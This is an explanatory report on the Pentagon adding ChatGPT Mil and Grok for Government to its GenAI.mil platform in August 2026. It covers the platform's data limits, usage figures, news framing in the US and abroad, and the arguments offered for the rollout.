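# Public reaction to ChatGPT and Grok joining the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

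## What the Pentagon launched on 31 August 2026

GenAI.mil is a website where people who work for the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) can use commercial generative AI. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, opened the site in December 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 it added ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, and Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's companies. More than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors have access to the site.

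The Pentagon had promised Grok in December 2025 and ChatGPT in February 2026, and people had argued publicly for months about the military using both chatbots before they arrived. Some outlets covered the launch within hours, but most coverage ran in the first days of September. The Washington Examiner published *Pentagon launches Musk’s Grok for military use* (2026) shortly after 1 p.m. Washington time on the day of the launch.

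### The platform and its data limits

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) helps run GenAI.mil with the department's research and engineering branch. According to CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), Gemini would be the first of several models on the site, and all staff would get free training. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the site to the workforce by email. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, a story for the Pentagon's news service, quoted him telling everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately."

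The site has the functions of an ordinary office chatbot. Users can chat, upload files, run longer research tasks and return to old chats, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The site also offers retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant passages in documents the user has supplied and gives them to the model along with the question. A similar link to web search lets the model check its answers against current pages.

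What staff may type into GenAI.mil depends on how sensitive the information is and what data the system is cleared to hold. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that the government must still protect, such as a company's contract bid or technical drawings of equipment. An Impact Level (IL) is the Pentagon's rating of how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. All three chatbots on GenAI.mil have IL5 clearance. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, a launch-day report for the trade site DefenseScoop, described IL5 as the highest authorization for sensitive data that is neither public nor classified. Classified work falls under IL6 and IL7. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* noted that the Pentagon made separate agreements for its classified networks in May 2026.

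An Impact Level limits the data a system may hold but does not restrict what people use the system for. An officer could draft a supply plan for a combat deployment on an IL5 system, provided that nothing in the plan was classified. When the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government had IL5 accreditation, it was vouching for the security of the environment where they run, not for the accuracy or good judgment of their answers.

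The site's clearance for CUI does not cover every kind of sensitive record. When the Marine Corps chose GenAI.mil as its official generative AI platform, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that Marines could not use it for personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified material.

### The two new tools

In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War promised a familiar commercial product inside a secure environment, built around chat, files, projects and custom GPTs. A project keeps the conversations and documents for one job together. A custom GPT is a copy of the chatbot that a user has given standing instructions for a recurring task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave Vincent the examples of filling out travel forms and responding to contracting opportunities. The same person mentioned a search function that gives detailed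 citations, and said the tool ran on the GPT-5.4 Terra model, with GPT-5.6 Terra to follow soon.

The Pentagon expects staff to use ChatGPT Mil for unclassified work that involves a lot of documents, such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), published on 9 February, gave more specific examples of typical work: summarizing policy and guidance, drafting and reviewing procurement papers, and producing internal reports and compliance checklists. OpenAI also said that data on GenAI.mil would stay inside the government environment and that it would not use the data to train its public or commercial models.

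Grok for Government has similar core features under different names. The Department of War release on Grok listed three reasoning modes, called Auto, Fast and Expert, and "deep-thinking inference", which means that the model spends more computation on a problem before it answers. Users also get customizable workspaces, projects that persist between sessions, and reusable "playbooks". The Pentagon said that playbooks "capture and scale institutional knowledge", which presumably means that someone who has worked out how to do a task can save the method for colleagues. The Pentagon did not give a version number for the model, and Vincent got no reply from xAI or SpaceX.

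The Grok announcement has a more military tone than the ChatGPT one. The Pentagon wrote that the tool would let the armed forces "execute missions faster and with greater precision", but the examples it gave in the same sentence were market research for equipment buyers and supply chain management for logisticians.

In December 2025, the Department of War announced in *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* that users would get "real‑time global insights" from X, Musk's social network. The Pentagon did not mention X when it launched the tool in August, and it did not explain the omission.

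On paper, the two products overlap a good deal with each other and with Gemini. Neither release included test results, an error rate or any comparison between the models. The closest thing to a comparison came from a defense official who spoke anonymously for Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). The official preferred Gemini for searching and for pulling material from particular sources, and ChatGPT for working with text, and wanted staff to be able to choose. Lopez described the choice as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion." Officials had once promised a fourth model, Anthropic's Claude, but a contract dispute over limits on its use has kept it off the platform.

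### Starshield AI, SpaceX and xAI

News coverage used several names for the supplier of Grok for Government and sometimes confused them. Musk's AI company, xAI, developed Grok. Vincent reported that Musk merged xAI with SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, earlier in 2026, and the Washington Examiner called the merged company SpaceXAI. Starshield was a SpaceX government brand before the Pentagon launched Grok, and Gizmodo described it as the company's secure satellite network. The name "Starshield AI" extends that brand to Grok.

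Grok's supplier appears under different names, which matters mostly for reading older documents. The Washington Examiner wrote that the launch came more than a year after a contract with Starshield AI, but xAI won that contract in 2025. The Pentagon's December 2025 announcement also refers to xAI, while the May 2026 list of suppliers for the classified networks includes the same supplier as SpaceX.

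### How many people use GenAI.mil

The Pentagon said in the Grok release that GenAI.mil had "onboarded" more than 1.7 million unique users out of more than 3 million personnel. That is a little over half the workforce, or just under half if the total is 3.5 million, the figure Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has used.

Those 1.7 million people had joined a site that offered Gemini, so the total is evidence that the platform spread fast, but not evidence of demand for ChatGPT or Grok. Most of the growth came well before the launch. The Pentagon announced its millionth user in February 2026, two months after the site opened. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that the count was almost 1.7 million by 2 July, so it barely changed over the rest of the summer.

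Officials have given conflicting accounts of how often people use the site. In June, according to DefenseScoop (2026), Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". In September James Mazol, a deputy to Michael, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*. Mazol's account is more plausible. In May, according to CDO Magazine, the Pentagon reported 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users, or about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months. Many of those people had joined late, so the average understates how much an established user does, but it is still far below what daily use by everyone would produce.

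On 22 September, Mazol gave a total for everyone who had ever used the site. Two days later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a larger figure for a single week. Mazol may have been repeating the August number, or the two officials may have been counting different things. If the higher figure is right, use rose sharply in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, but that alone would not show that the new tools caused the increase.

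### From the first contracts to the launch

The route to 31 August took a little over a year:

- July 2025: Google, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had contracts with the Pentagon to adapt their commercial AI for it. SOAA gave the value as $200 million each. That sum is a maximum, at least in OpenAI's case: Chomsky, in *U.S. Departemnt of War’s GenAI.mil reaches one million users*, described a contract "with a ceiling of $200 million". OpenAI's award had come slightly earlier than the rest, in June.
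- 9 December 2025: The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil with Gemini.
- Later in December 2025: The Pentagon signed an agreement with xAI to put Grok on the platform, with a target of early 2026.
- January 2026: Hegseth gave a speech on military AI at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. The Pentagon's new AI strategy made GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects, Breaking Defense reported, and GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reproduced its description of the project as access to models "including Gemini and Grok".
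- 9 February 2026: The Pentagon and OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the platform. The official release was Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*.
- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon launched both tools.

Both tools launched late, Grok by several months and ChatGPT by about eight weeks. Kelley and Konkel (2026) had reported in mid-June, in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, that ChatGPT was expected in early July. In its launch releases, the Pentagon gave no reason for either delay.

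Because Grok launched long after it was announced, sources differ on when it became available. When the Air Force and Space Force adopted GenAI.mil early in 2026, MeriTalk reported that the platform already offered xAI's tools alongside Gemini. The January strategy could give the same impression. But DefenseScoop still described Grok as a planned addition in June, and the Pentagon dates the launch to 31 August. Criticism of "Grok on GenAI.mil" from the first half of 2026 was therefore about the plan to add it.

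### Whether the platform has changed its name

In September 2026, shortly after the launch, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new label did not mark any technical advance. In mid-November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, and its website moved from AI.mil to SI.mil.

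GenAI.mil appears to have kept its name. Officials were still using it in late September, and Vincent's 24 November account of the changes covers the office and its website but mentions no new name for the platform. That could still change. In its renaming announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), the Pentagon said it would extend the new branding to "enterprise applications" over the following weeks, and GenAI.mil is one of those. It also said that existing programs would continue without interruption.

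## How news outlets in the United States and abroad framed the launch

Most journalists who covered the launch described it as an expansion of office software. The facts they reported hardly differed, because nearly all of them started from the same two press releases, but their headlines varied much more. Some outlets announced that the Pentagon had given its employees new AI tools, others that the US military had got "its own ChatGPT" or that Elon Musk's chatbot had gone into "military use". Some writers used the launch largely to revisit the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic.

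### What the Pentagon and OpenAI gave reporters

The Pentagon put out one release for each chatbot, and both mix office language with military language, so an editor could put either paperwork or warfighters in the headline and still quote the Pentagon correctly. In its release on ChatGPT Mil, the Department of War said the tool supports "document-heavy unclassified work" and is "tailored to warfighter needs". "Warfighter" is Pentagon jargon for a member of the armed forces, though officials use it loosely. In the release on Grok for Government, the department promised the warfighter "immediate productivity gains".

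The Pentagon's own news service presented the launch as routine administrative news, running the story by Lopez under the headline "ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options".

Patrick Tucker of Defense One, a trade site on military affairs, had a head start on other reporters because Pentagon and OpenAI officials talked to him before the announcement. His story went online at 9 a.m. Washington time on 31 August, and Nextgov/FCW ran the same text. Tucker reported only ChatGPT's launch. He mentioned the December 2025 agreement on Grok but said no formal deployment had followed. Grok joined the platform within hours. Either the officials had not told him that Grok was coming the same day, or he was not free to report it.

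After the announcement, OpenAI's head of government sales, Joe Larson, sent a statement to Fortune, and a person familiar with the company's work explained to the magazine what ChatGPT Mil was for. SpaceX was less forthcoming. Neither company had replied when Gizmodo published *US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for ‘Warfighters’*. As a result, the coverage has a fair amount of detail about the uses of ChatGPT Mil, much of it from OpenAI, but very little about Grok beyond what was in the Pentagon's release.

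### A workplace rollout

Federal News Network, which covers the US civil service, had perhaps the plainest headline: "Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees". It appears in PULSE's *Pentagon brings on Grok and ChatGPT for military use* (2026), a page that collects headlines on the launch. The third tool is presumably Gemini. The word "employees" makes the launch sound like a routine introduction of workplace software.

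The technology trade site eWeek took a similar approach for people who run corporate IT. *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* (2026) presented ChatGPT Mil as help with government employees' time-consuming everyday work. It then argued that a company that approves an AI platform for sensitive data must still decide which model suits which task and when a person has to check the output. This argument did not appear in the releases, and it was one of the few times a reporter distinguished security approval from accuracy.

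Fortune combined the workplace frame with military language. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to…* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) refers to "warfighter needs" at the end of its headline, but the article is about daily workflows. A source familiar with OpenAI's work told Fortune that most military work is unclassified and consists of routine paperwork in human resources, logistics and contracting.

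Quiroz-Gutierrez also cited DefenseScoop's reporting on the original GenAI.mil rollout in December 2025, when a pop-up reading "I want YOU to use AI" appeared on work computers without warning. A senior Army official and others in the same office wondered whether hackers had put it there, and were reassured only when they saw Hegseth's memo and his videos on social media. None of the other launch reports discussed here mentioned this, although it bears on how well the Pentagon introduces such tools to its staff.

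The Washington news site NOTUS used a similar frame in *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok*, which had the words "unclassified work" in its subheading, but it asked harder questions. The reporter noticed that the ChatGPT Mil announcement listed "planning" among the uses without saying what kind, and asked the Pentagon whether staff could use the tools for targeting, weapons-related work or decisions about force. An official replied that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, but did not address those uses.

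NOTUS also presented "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use for work without authorization, as a security concern for the launch. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had warned in June that such tools could leak data, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to assess the cybersecurity risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software. The June warning could equally support the launch, since GenAI.mil gives staff an authorized alternative.

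Two trade outlets wrote for readers who already knew the platform. DefenseScoop's headline on Vincent's story called GenAI.mil an "enterprise genAI portal", and the subheading described a "long-anticipated integration". ClearanceJobs, a site for people who hold security clearances, wrote that the Pentagon had adopted both chatbots for "unclassified military use". That phrase is more exact than most of the headlines because it identifies the users and the limit on the data.

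### The military's own ChatGPT

Tucker's headline was "The US military gets its own ChatGPT today", which does not mention Grok. The comparison with a product that hundreds of millions of people have used makes the news easy to picture.

According to the article, which Nextgov/FCW reprinted, ChatGPT Mil differs from the public ChatGPT mostly in where it runs and who has tested it. A defense official told Tucker that CUI cannot go into a commercial model, so engineers had to build a separate version in its own environment. A former defense official who had worked on such tests called the preparation "arduous". Engineers have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's IT, builds the environment. The National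 Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out.

Natalie Oliverio, a Navy veteran, used almost the same headline for a different readership. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) relied on the releases and Tucker's interviews, and added rules that its readers have to follow. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Navy had made GenAI.mil the mandatory generative AI platform for controlled unclassified information (CUI) in the Navy and Marine Corps, and told commands to switch to it by 30 April. For those readers, the launch added another model to software they already had to use.

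Military Times clearly distinguished GenAI.mil from the AI that the Pentagon is developing for combat on classified networks. It also repeated, without outside confirmation, an example of time savings that the Pentagon had given Congress in May. Oliverio did not mention Anthropic, which was unusual among the longer reports.

### "Military use"

The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, ran the headline "Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use". It left out ChatGPT, just as Defense One had left out Grok, so people who read only one of the two would have had different ideas of what the Pentagon had launched. Of the headlines compared here, only the Examiner's mentions Musk.

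The headline's phrase "military use" is accurate in the sense that a military department is using the product, but it could cover anything from a travel form to an air strike, and the rest of the headline doesn't narrow it down. The Washington Examiner gave the limit in its second paragraph by quoting the release on CUI at IL5, but didn't explain either term there.

Shortened versions of the story can omit the qualification altogether. Modern Action's *Pentagon adopts Grok and ChatGPT for military applications* (2026) is a brief automated summary of one article from The Hill, a Washington newspaper. According to the summary, the chatbots would "enhance military operations" and the Pentagon aimed to integrate AI tools "into defense strategies". It omits the words "unclassified", "paperwork" and "logistics". People who get their news in this form could reasonably have concluded that ChatGPT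 was now helping to run military operations, though the summary is not evidence of how The Hill itself covered the launch.

### The quarrel with Anthropic, and a story for investors

Gizmodo, a technology site, began with the releases but devoted eight of its article's nineteen paragraphs to Anthropic. It shifted to Anthropic when it reached the Pentagon's claim that offering several models helps it avoid "vendor lock-in", or depending so heavily on one supplier that leaving becomes difficult. Gizmodo called that "an interesting concern given its ongoing feud with Anthropic". Military Times had reported the same claim without comment, as one of the benefits of adding Grok.

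Reporters had good reason to mention Anthropic because a federal judge had ruled for the company against the government only the week before. Quiroz-Gutierrez, NOTUS and eWeek all mentioned the ruling. Several writers emphasized Claude's absence. Fortune called it "notably absent", and Gizmodo described it as the only major model missing. This gave the reports some conflict that the releases lacked, but the conflict was over contract terms, so readers learned little from it about whether ChatGPT Mil or Grok for Government was any good.

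Investor's Business Daily instead focused on SpaceX. Its headline, as PULSE listed it, was "SpaceX, DOD Relationship Deepens With AI Integration. NASA Delays Space Station Mission." It treated Grok as one of two pieces of news about the company's government business and mentioned neither GenAI.mil nor ChatGPT.

### Names and pictures

Outlets also differed in what they called the department. Fortune, eWeek, ClearanceJobs, the Washington Examiner and the headline in Homeland Security Today used "Department of War" or "War Department", while Defense One, Military Times, NOTUS, Gizmodo and Federal News Network kept "Defense". The split does not obviously follow the outlets' politics. A business magazine and a technology trade site used "War", as did a conservative paper, perhaps because their writers were following the wording of the releases. Still, "War Department Launches Grok", the start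 of Homeland Security Today's headline, sounds more martial than "Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools".

The pictures at five outlets were tamer than some of the headlines, and none showed a weapon. Fortune and NOTUS used pictures of Hegseth, and eWeek used a Pentagon logo. DefenseScoop showed a phone screen with the icons of several AI apps. Defense One showed an Air Force captain teaching sailors at Pearl Harbor how to build AI agents.

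### Coverage abroad

The foreign reports appeared on technology sites or in the technology sections of general news sites. Chinese and Turkish reports were online before dawn in Washington on 1 September, half a day before Fortune's. Most of the foreign reports presented the launch as product news.

In India, the Free Press Journal ran copy from the news agency ANI under a headline that could serve as the title of a Pentagon release. *US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil* (2026) uses both official product names and the administration's name for the department. The rest of the headline describes "secure" AI access "Across The Joint Force", a Pentagon term for the armed services acting together that few newspaper readers in Mumbai would use. ANI's summary included the limit to "sensitive unclassified workloads", but it also listed "mission operations" alongside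 planning, logistics and administration, which makes the range of uses sound wider than the Pentagon's own examples did.

Webrazzi, a Turkish technology and startup site, was equally neutral but less official in tone. Its 2026 headline, *ChatGPT ve Grok, Pentagon'un yapay zeka platformuna dahil oldu*, translates as "ChatGPT and Grok have joined the Pentagon's AI platform". The summary below it gives the scale as 3 million military and civilian staff but omits the limit on data.

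The French report, *Le Pentagone fait appel à Grok et à ChatGPT*, appeared on Developpez.com, a site for software developers. Its headline continues, in translation, "for military purposes, and lengthens the list of AI use cases that arouse heated ethical, political and legal controversies". The first half is almost a word-for-word translation of "Pentagon brings on Grok and ChatGPT for military use", the heading on the PULSE page, so Developpez.com may have been working from an American article. None of the American headlines includes an equivalent of the second half.

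Developpez.com brought in controversy by covering the Pentagon's adoption of AI in general, on the battlefield as well as in administration. Its summary correctly states that the two chatbots are for unclassified purposes. The controversies in its headline concern the wider range of uses, to which the chatbots are the latest additions. This gives readers context that the product-news reports left out, but the headline can suggest that these particular tools are going to the battlefield.

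The Chinese coverage was the mildest of all. On 1 September, two large portals, Ifeng and Sina, carried a report of four short paragraphs by the technology news site IT Home, titled *美国五角大楼部署定制版ChatGPT和Grok AI助手* ("US Pentagon deploys customized ChatGPT and Grok AI assistants") (Ifeng, 2026; Sina, 2026). IT Home explained in the first sentence that the tools were for everyday unclassified tasks, and it did not mention Anthropic, Musk or military competition between the United States and China.

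In Britain, TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'* took its headline from the Pentagon's release but did not mention that the tools are for unclassified work. It changed the Pentagon's phrase "document-heavy unclassified work" to "document-heavy tasks". TechRadar also suggested that Google and OpenAI had agreed to broad terms of use because of what had happened to Anthropic, but it offered no evidence about the companies' motives.

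### The headlines side by side

The table sets out the news reports by frame. Headlines from France, Turkey and China are in translation, and an ellipsis marks a cut.

| Outlet | Country | Headline | Main frame | Mention of unclassified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal News Network | US | Defense Dept opens use of three major AI tools for employees | Workplace rollout | Not in the headline |
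| eWeek | US | Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform | Workplace rollout | Yes |
| Fortune, by Quiroz-Gutierrez | US | …3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok… | Workplace rollout | Yes, from the fifth paragraph |
| NOTUS | US | Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok | Workplace rollout, with questions about limits | Yes, in the subheading |
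| DefenseScoop, by Vincent | US | Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal | Workplace rollout | Yes, in explaining IL5 |
| Homeland Security Today | US | War Department Launches Grok for Government And ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil | Official announcement | Not in the headline |
| Defense One and Nextgov/FCW | US | The US military gets its own ChatGPT today | The military's own chatbot | Yes, in the subheading |
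| Military Times | US | The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform | The military's own chatbot | Yes, in the second paragraph |
| Washington Examiner | US | Pentagon launches Musk's Grok for military use | Military use | Only in the term CUI |
| Modern Action, from The Hill | US | Pentagon adopts Grok and ChatGPT for military applications | Military use | No |
| Gizmodo | US | US Military Rolls Out Custom Versions of ChatGPT and Grok for 'Warfighters' | Feud with Anthropic | Yes |
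| Investor's Business Daily | US | SpaceX, DOD Relationship Deepens With AI Integration… | Business story | Not in the headline |
| TechRadar | UK | Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs' | Product news | No |
| Free Press Journal, from ANI | India | US Department Of War Deploys ChatGPT Mil, Grok For Government On GenAI.mil… | Official announcement | Yes, in the summary |
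| Developpez.com | France | The Pentagon turns to Grok and ChatGPT for military purposes… | Controversy over military AI | Yes, in the summary |
| Webrazzi | Turkey | ChatGPT and Grok have joined the Pentagon's AI platform | Product news | Not in the headline or summary |
| IT Home, on Ifeng and Sina | China | US Pentagon deploys customized ChatGPT and Grok AI assistants | Workplace rollout | Yes, in the first sentence |

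None of these headlines contains the word "unclassified". Several editors put it just below, in a subheading or summary, but people who saw only the headline in a feed had to guess what the military wanted the chatbots for.

### How much came from the releases

Gizmodo, eWeek, TechRadar and ClearanceJobs all printed the Grok release's sentence about "immediate productivity gains" for the warfighter. Fortune, Gizmodo and TechRadar repeated the promise that troops would carry out missions "faster and with greater precision". These outlets used quotation marks or named the Pentagon as the source, but none asked what the productivity gains were or how anyone had measured them.

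TechRadar and the IT Home report on Ifeng did the least original reporting on the tools. Gizmodo and eWeek took their product descriptions from the releases and added background on Anthropic, and eWeek also added its own analysis. Tucker, Vincent and Quiroz-Gutierrez had their own sources, and NOTUS asked the Pentagon a question directly. This extra reporting made the articles more informative but not much more independent, because most of the people who talked about the tools worked for the Pentagon or spoke for OpenAI.

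Outlets differed in how they described the 1.7 million users the Pentagon said it had "onboarded." eWeek wrote that they "have joined" and NOTUS that they "have used the platform," both fair paraphrases. TechRadar wrote that they "are actively using" the site, which probably overstated regular use by a wide margin, since a Pentagon official later counted only about half a million near-daily users.

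News outlets also applied the phrase "warfighter needs" more broadly than the release did. The release used it to describe ChatGPT Mil, while Fortune's headline applied it to the whole GenAI.mil platform and TechRadar applied it to both chatbots. The Pentagon would probably not object to either version, but readers might well conclude that OpenAI and SpaceX had designed these models for fighting.

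A more serious change concerned combat. Officials told Tucker in background conversations that they "don't want" to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. Military Times, citing him, wrote that they "do not intend" to. IT Home, in a report on Ifeng, stated in bold type that neither model may be used for combat operations or targeting, and gave the Pentagon's website as its source. But NOTUS found that the announcement did not specify whether staff could use ChatGPT Mil for targeting, and the Pentagon declined to rule it out. IT Home most likely turned the preference officials had expressed to Tucker into a formal rule, giving its Chinese readers a firmer assurance than the Pentagon was willing to give NOTUS.

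### The absence of critics

Eight of the news reports are long enough to judge by whom they quote: those in Fortune, NOTUS, Gizmodo, eWeek, Defense One, Military Times, TechRadar and IT Home. None quotes an independent critic of the launch, and no academic, campaigner or member of Congress comments on it in any of them. The closest to an outside source is the former defense official in Tucker's report, who described how the security testing works and did not criticize the product.

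The only skepticism in the eight reports comes from the journalists themselves. NOTUS asked a question that went unanswered, eWeek warned about accuracy, and Gizmodo mentioned vendor lock-in in passing. None of the reports raises the objections to Grok that people had been making publicly for months. This may be partly because the launch was expected and reporters had to write up two press releases quickly that day.

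Direct criticism appeared a week later, on 7 September, when Foreign Policy in Focus, a site for scholars and activists who want a more responsible US foreign policy, published Michael Aaron Cody's opinion piece *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026). Cody opened with the launch and linked to both releases. He cited the same IL5 accreditation that other writers had repeated as a sign of security, but under that headline and a subheading about "the erosion of discipline". He wrote of "corporate AI" entering the daily infrastructure of the American military, whereas the Pentagon had described a "familiar commercial experience".

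## The case for giving the tools to the workforce

Most public advocates of putting ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil work for the Pentagon or one of its suppliers. They say that chatbots save time on paperwork, that several suppliers are safer than one, that the United States must adopt AI quickly to stay ahead of its rivals, and that an approved tool protects data better than a consumer chatbot. Outside support is more limited. SOAA, a group for special operations troops and veterans, titled its article on the platform "Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier". A former Air Force scientist and a writer in the conservative Washington Examiner backed parts of the case before the two chatbots arrived.

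### Time saved on paperwork

OpenAI's Joe Larson told Fortune that ChatGPT would free up time so that staff "can focus on the mission" (Quiroz-Gutierrez). His argument depends on most military work being routine and unclassified, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work told the magazine that it is. An OpenAI official told Nextgov/FCW that Northern Command, which defends the US homeland, could use the chatbot to plan disaster relief with FEMA, the civilian emergency agency. The official said logisticians could also use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates or to draft transport requirements.

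Jonathan Hudgins, a Google employee and Air Force reservist, estimated that administrative tasks take up two to three hours of a service member's day. He gave the estimate in *GenAI.mil*, an article that Google sponsored on the website of AFCEA, a military communications association. The estimate doesn't measure how much of that time a chatbot would save.

In DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described someone loading papers into the tool and getting a draft of an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. He did not name the report or say whether the five hours included checking the draft.

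Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the Pentagon's research branch, told a similar story in April. He said a short-staffed team used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress and told him it was the best they had written in five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). Glassman did not identify the report either, and only the team that wrote it judged its quality.

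Even if Michael's figure is right, reports to Congress are a small part of the Pentagon's paperwork. The department had to send Congress about 1,400 of them in 2020, according to TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can’*. If each one took 200 hours and a chatbot cut that to five, the Pentagon would save about 273,000 hours a year, or roughly 130 full-time jobs. Spread over 3 million people, that is less than six minutes each per year. So the productivity case depends on small savings in everyday tasks, which are harder to measure.

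The Pentagon does not appear to have published any measurements of the gains. The CDAO wrote that users were "cutting many tasks from months to days", but gave no data. Glassman said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compared this to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with PCs. That is reasonable for the workforce as a whole, but the Pentagon could still time two groups on the same task, one with a chatbot and one without.

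Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The GSA, the civilian agency that manages federal buildings and purchasing, studied the first five weeks of its chatbot. About 35% of its employees tried it, but the median user sent only six prompts. Users who answered a survey most often named efficiency and time savings as the benefit. But only 281 people responded, and frequent users were more likely to respond, which probably made the results more favorable. In a June article on AI in government, Fortune (2026) cited analysts who estimated time savings of up to an hour a day but found modest productivity gains at best.

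The Mack Institute at the Wharton business school has estimated a 17.2% rise in output for the US military, based on a model rather than on observing people at work. One of the studies behind the estimate found that people took longer over each case when they used GPT-4. The modelers put this down to inexperience with the tool and assumed that fewer errors would eventually make work faster. They may be right, but the 17.2% depends partly on the tool eventually speeding up work, when the study found that it slowed work down.

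GenAI.mil reminds users to double-check everything it produces, according to Joint Base San Antonio. Checking a travel form might take a minute, but checking a long report with many citations could use up much of the time saved.

Larson and Glassman also gave different accounts of what staff do with the time they save. Larson said they would spend it on the mission. Glassman said the department had lost "some really, really good people" through a resignation program and that GenAI.mil was helping the remaining staff cope. If he is right, some of the saved time goes to covering the work of people who left.

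### Several suppliers instead of one

An unnamed Pentagon official told Vincent on launch day that the department was building "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock". The Department of War went further in its Grok release, describing the addition as "eliminating vendor lock".

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic supports the more modest version. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers. This would have been much harder without other companies ready to take over. Still, even a fast-tracked move took more than half a year, and the Pentagon had chosen to make it. A supplier that failed or withdrew suddenly might leave it much less time.

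Having three suppliers also gives the Pentagon some bargaining power over price and lets staff switch chatbots if one goes down. Switching works best when each request stands alone, such as summarizing a memo that staff can paste into any of the three.

Switching between suppliers' tools is harder once people have built things inside one product. Projects, custom GPTs and playbooks can hold months of files, conversations and instructions. The Pentagon did not say in either release whether users can move this material from one supplier's tool to another's. Users could copy written instructions by hand, but instructions that work well with one model may need rewriting for another.

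Service members often change jobs every two to three years, according to AFCEA, and their knowledge of how to do a task can leave with them. A Grok playbook that records the method would solve this problem. But the more of an office's knowledge is stored in Grok playbooks, the harder it would be for that office to give up Grok. Many offices could depend on one supplier even if the Pentagon has three.

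Google also had almost nine months on the platform before the others arrived. By April, when Gemini was the only model available, staff had used GenAI.mil to create more than 100,000 agents, AI tools set up to carry out particular tasks. The CDAO later began moving data from GAMECHANGER, its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise. The Pentagon could reduce the risk by keeping its instructions and source documents in a format that any of the models can use, but it has not said whether it does.

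Adding suppliers also does little to relieve a shortage that affects all of them. Three weeks after the launch, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", as Harper reported. He meant computing power, which he said the whole industry was short of. He proposed matching the size of the model to the task. A choice of models helps with that only if staff or the software send simple jobs to the smaller ones.

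### Staying ahead of adversaries

In his December 2025 email to the workforce, Hegseth wrote, "By mastering this tool, we will outpace our adversaries." Lopez quoted the line again after the August launch. Around the time of Hegseth's email, Michael said there was "no prize for second place" in AI and pointed to China's military buildup, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *GenAI.mil Makes Debut as DOW Pushes Commercial AI at Scale*. The White House's AI Action Plan likewise ties military preeminence to aggressive adoption of AI.

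It is not obvious how faster paperwork would help the United States compete with China. Michael argued that people learn a new technology by using it. On this view, drafting a job description is partly practice. He compared GenAI.mil to the first touchscreen phones, which puzzled people used to keyboards. In June he added that the Pentagon was starting with simple uses and would move to harder ones as staff became more familiar with AI.

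Collen Roller, a former Air Force Research Laboratory scientist, made a milder version of the same case, without mentioning adversaries. He had founded NIPRGPT, an experimental military chatbot that the laboratory released in 2024. In December he told GovCIO Media & Research that GenAI.mil was "the next step" and that he hoped it would make powerful commercial models easier for service members to start using.

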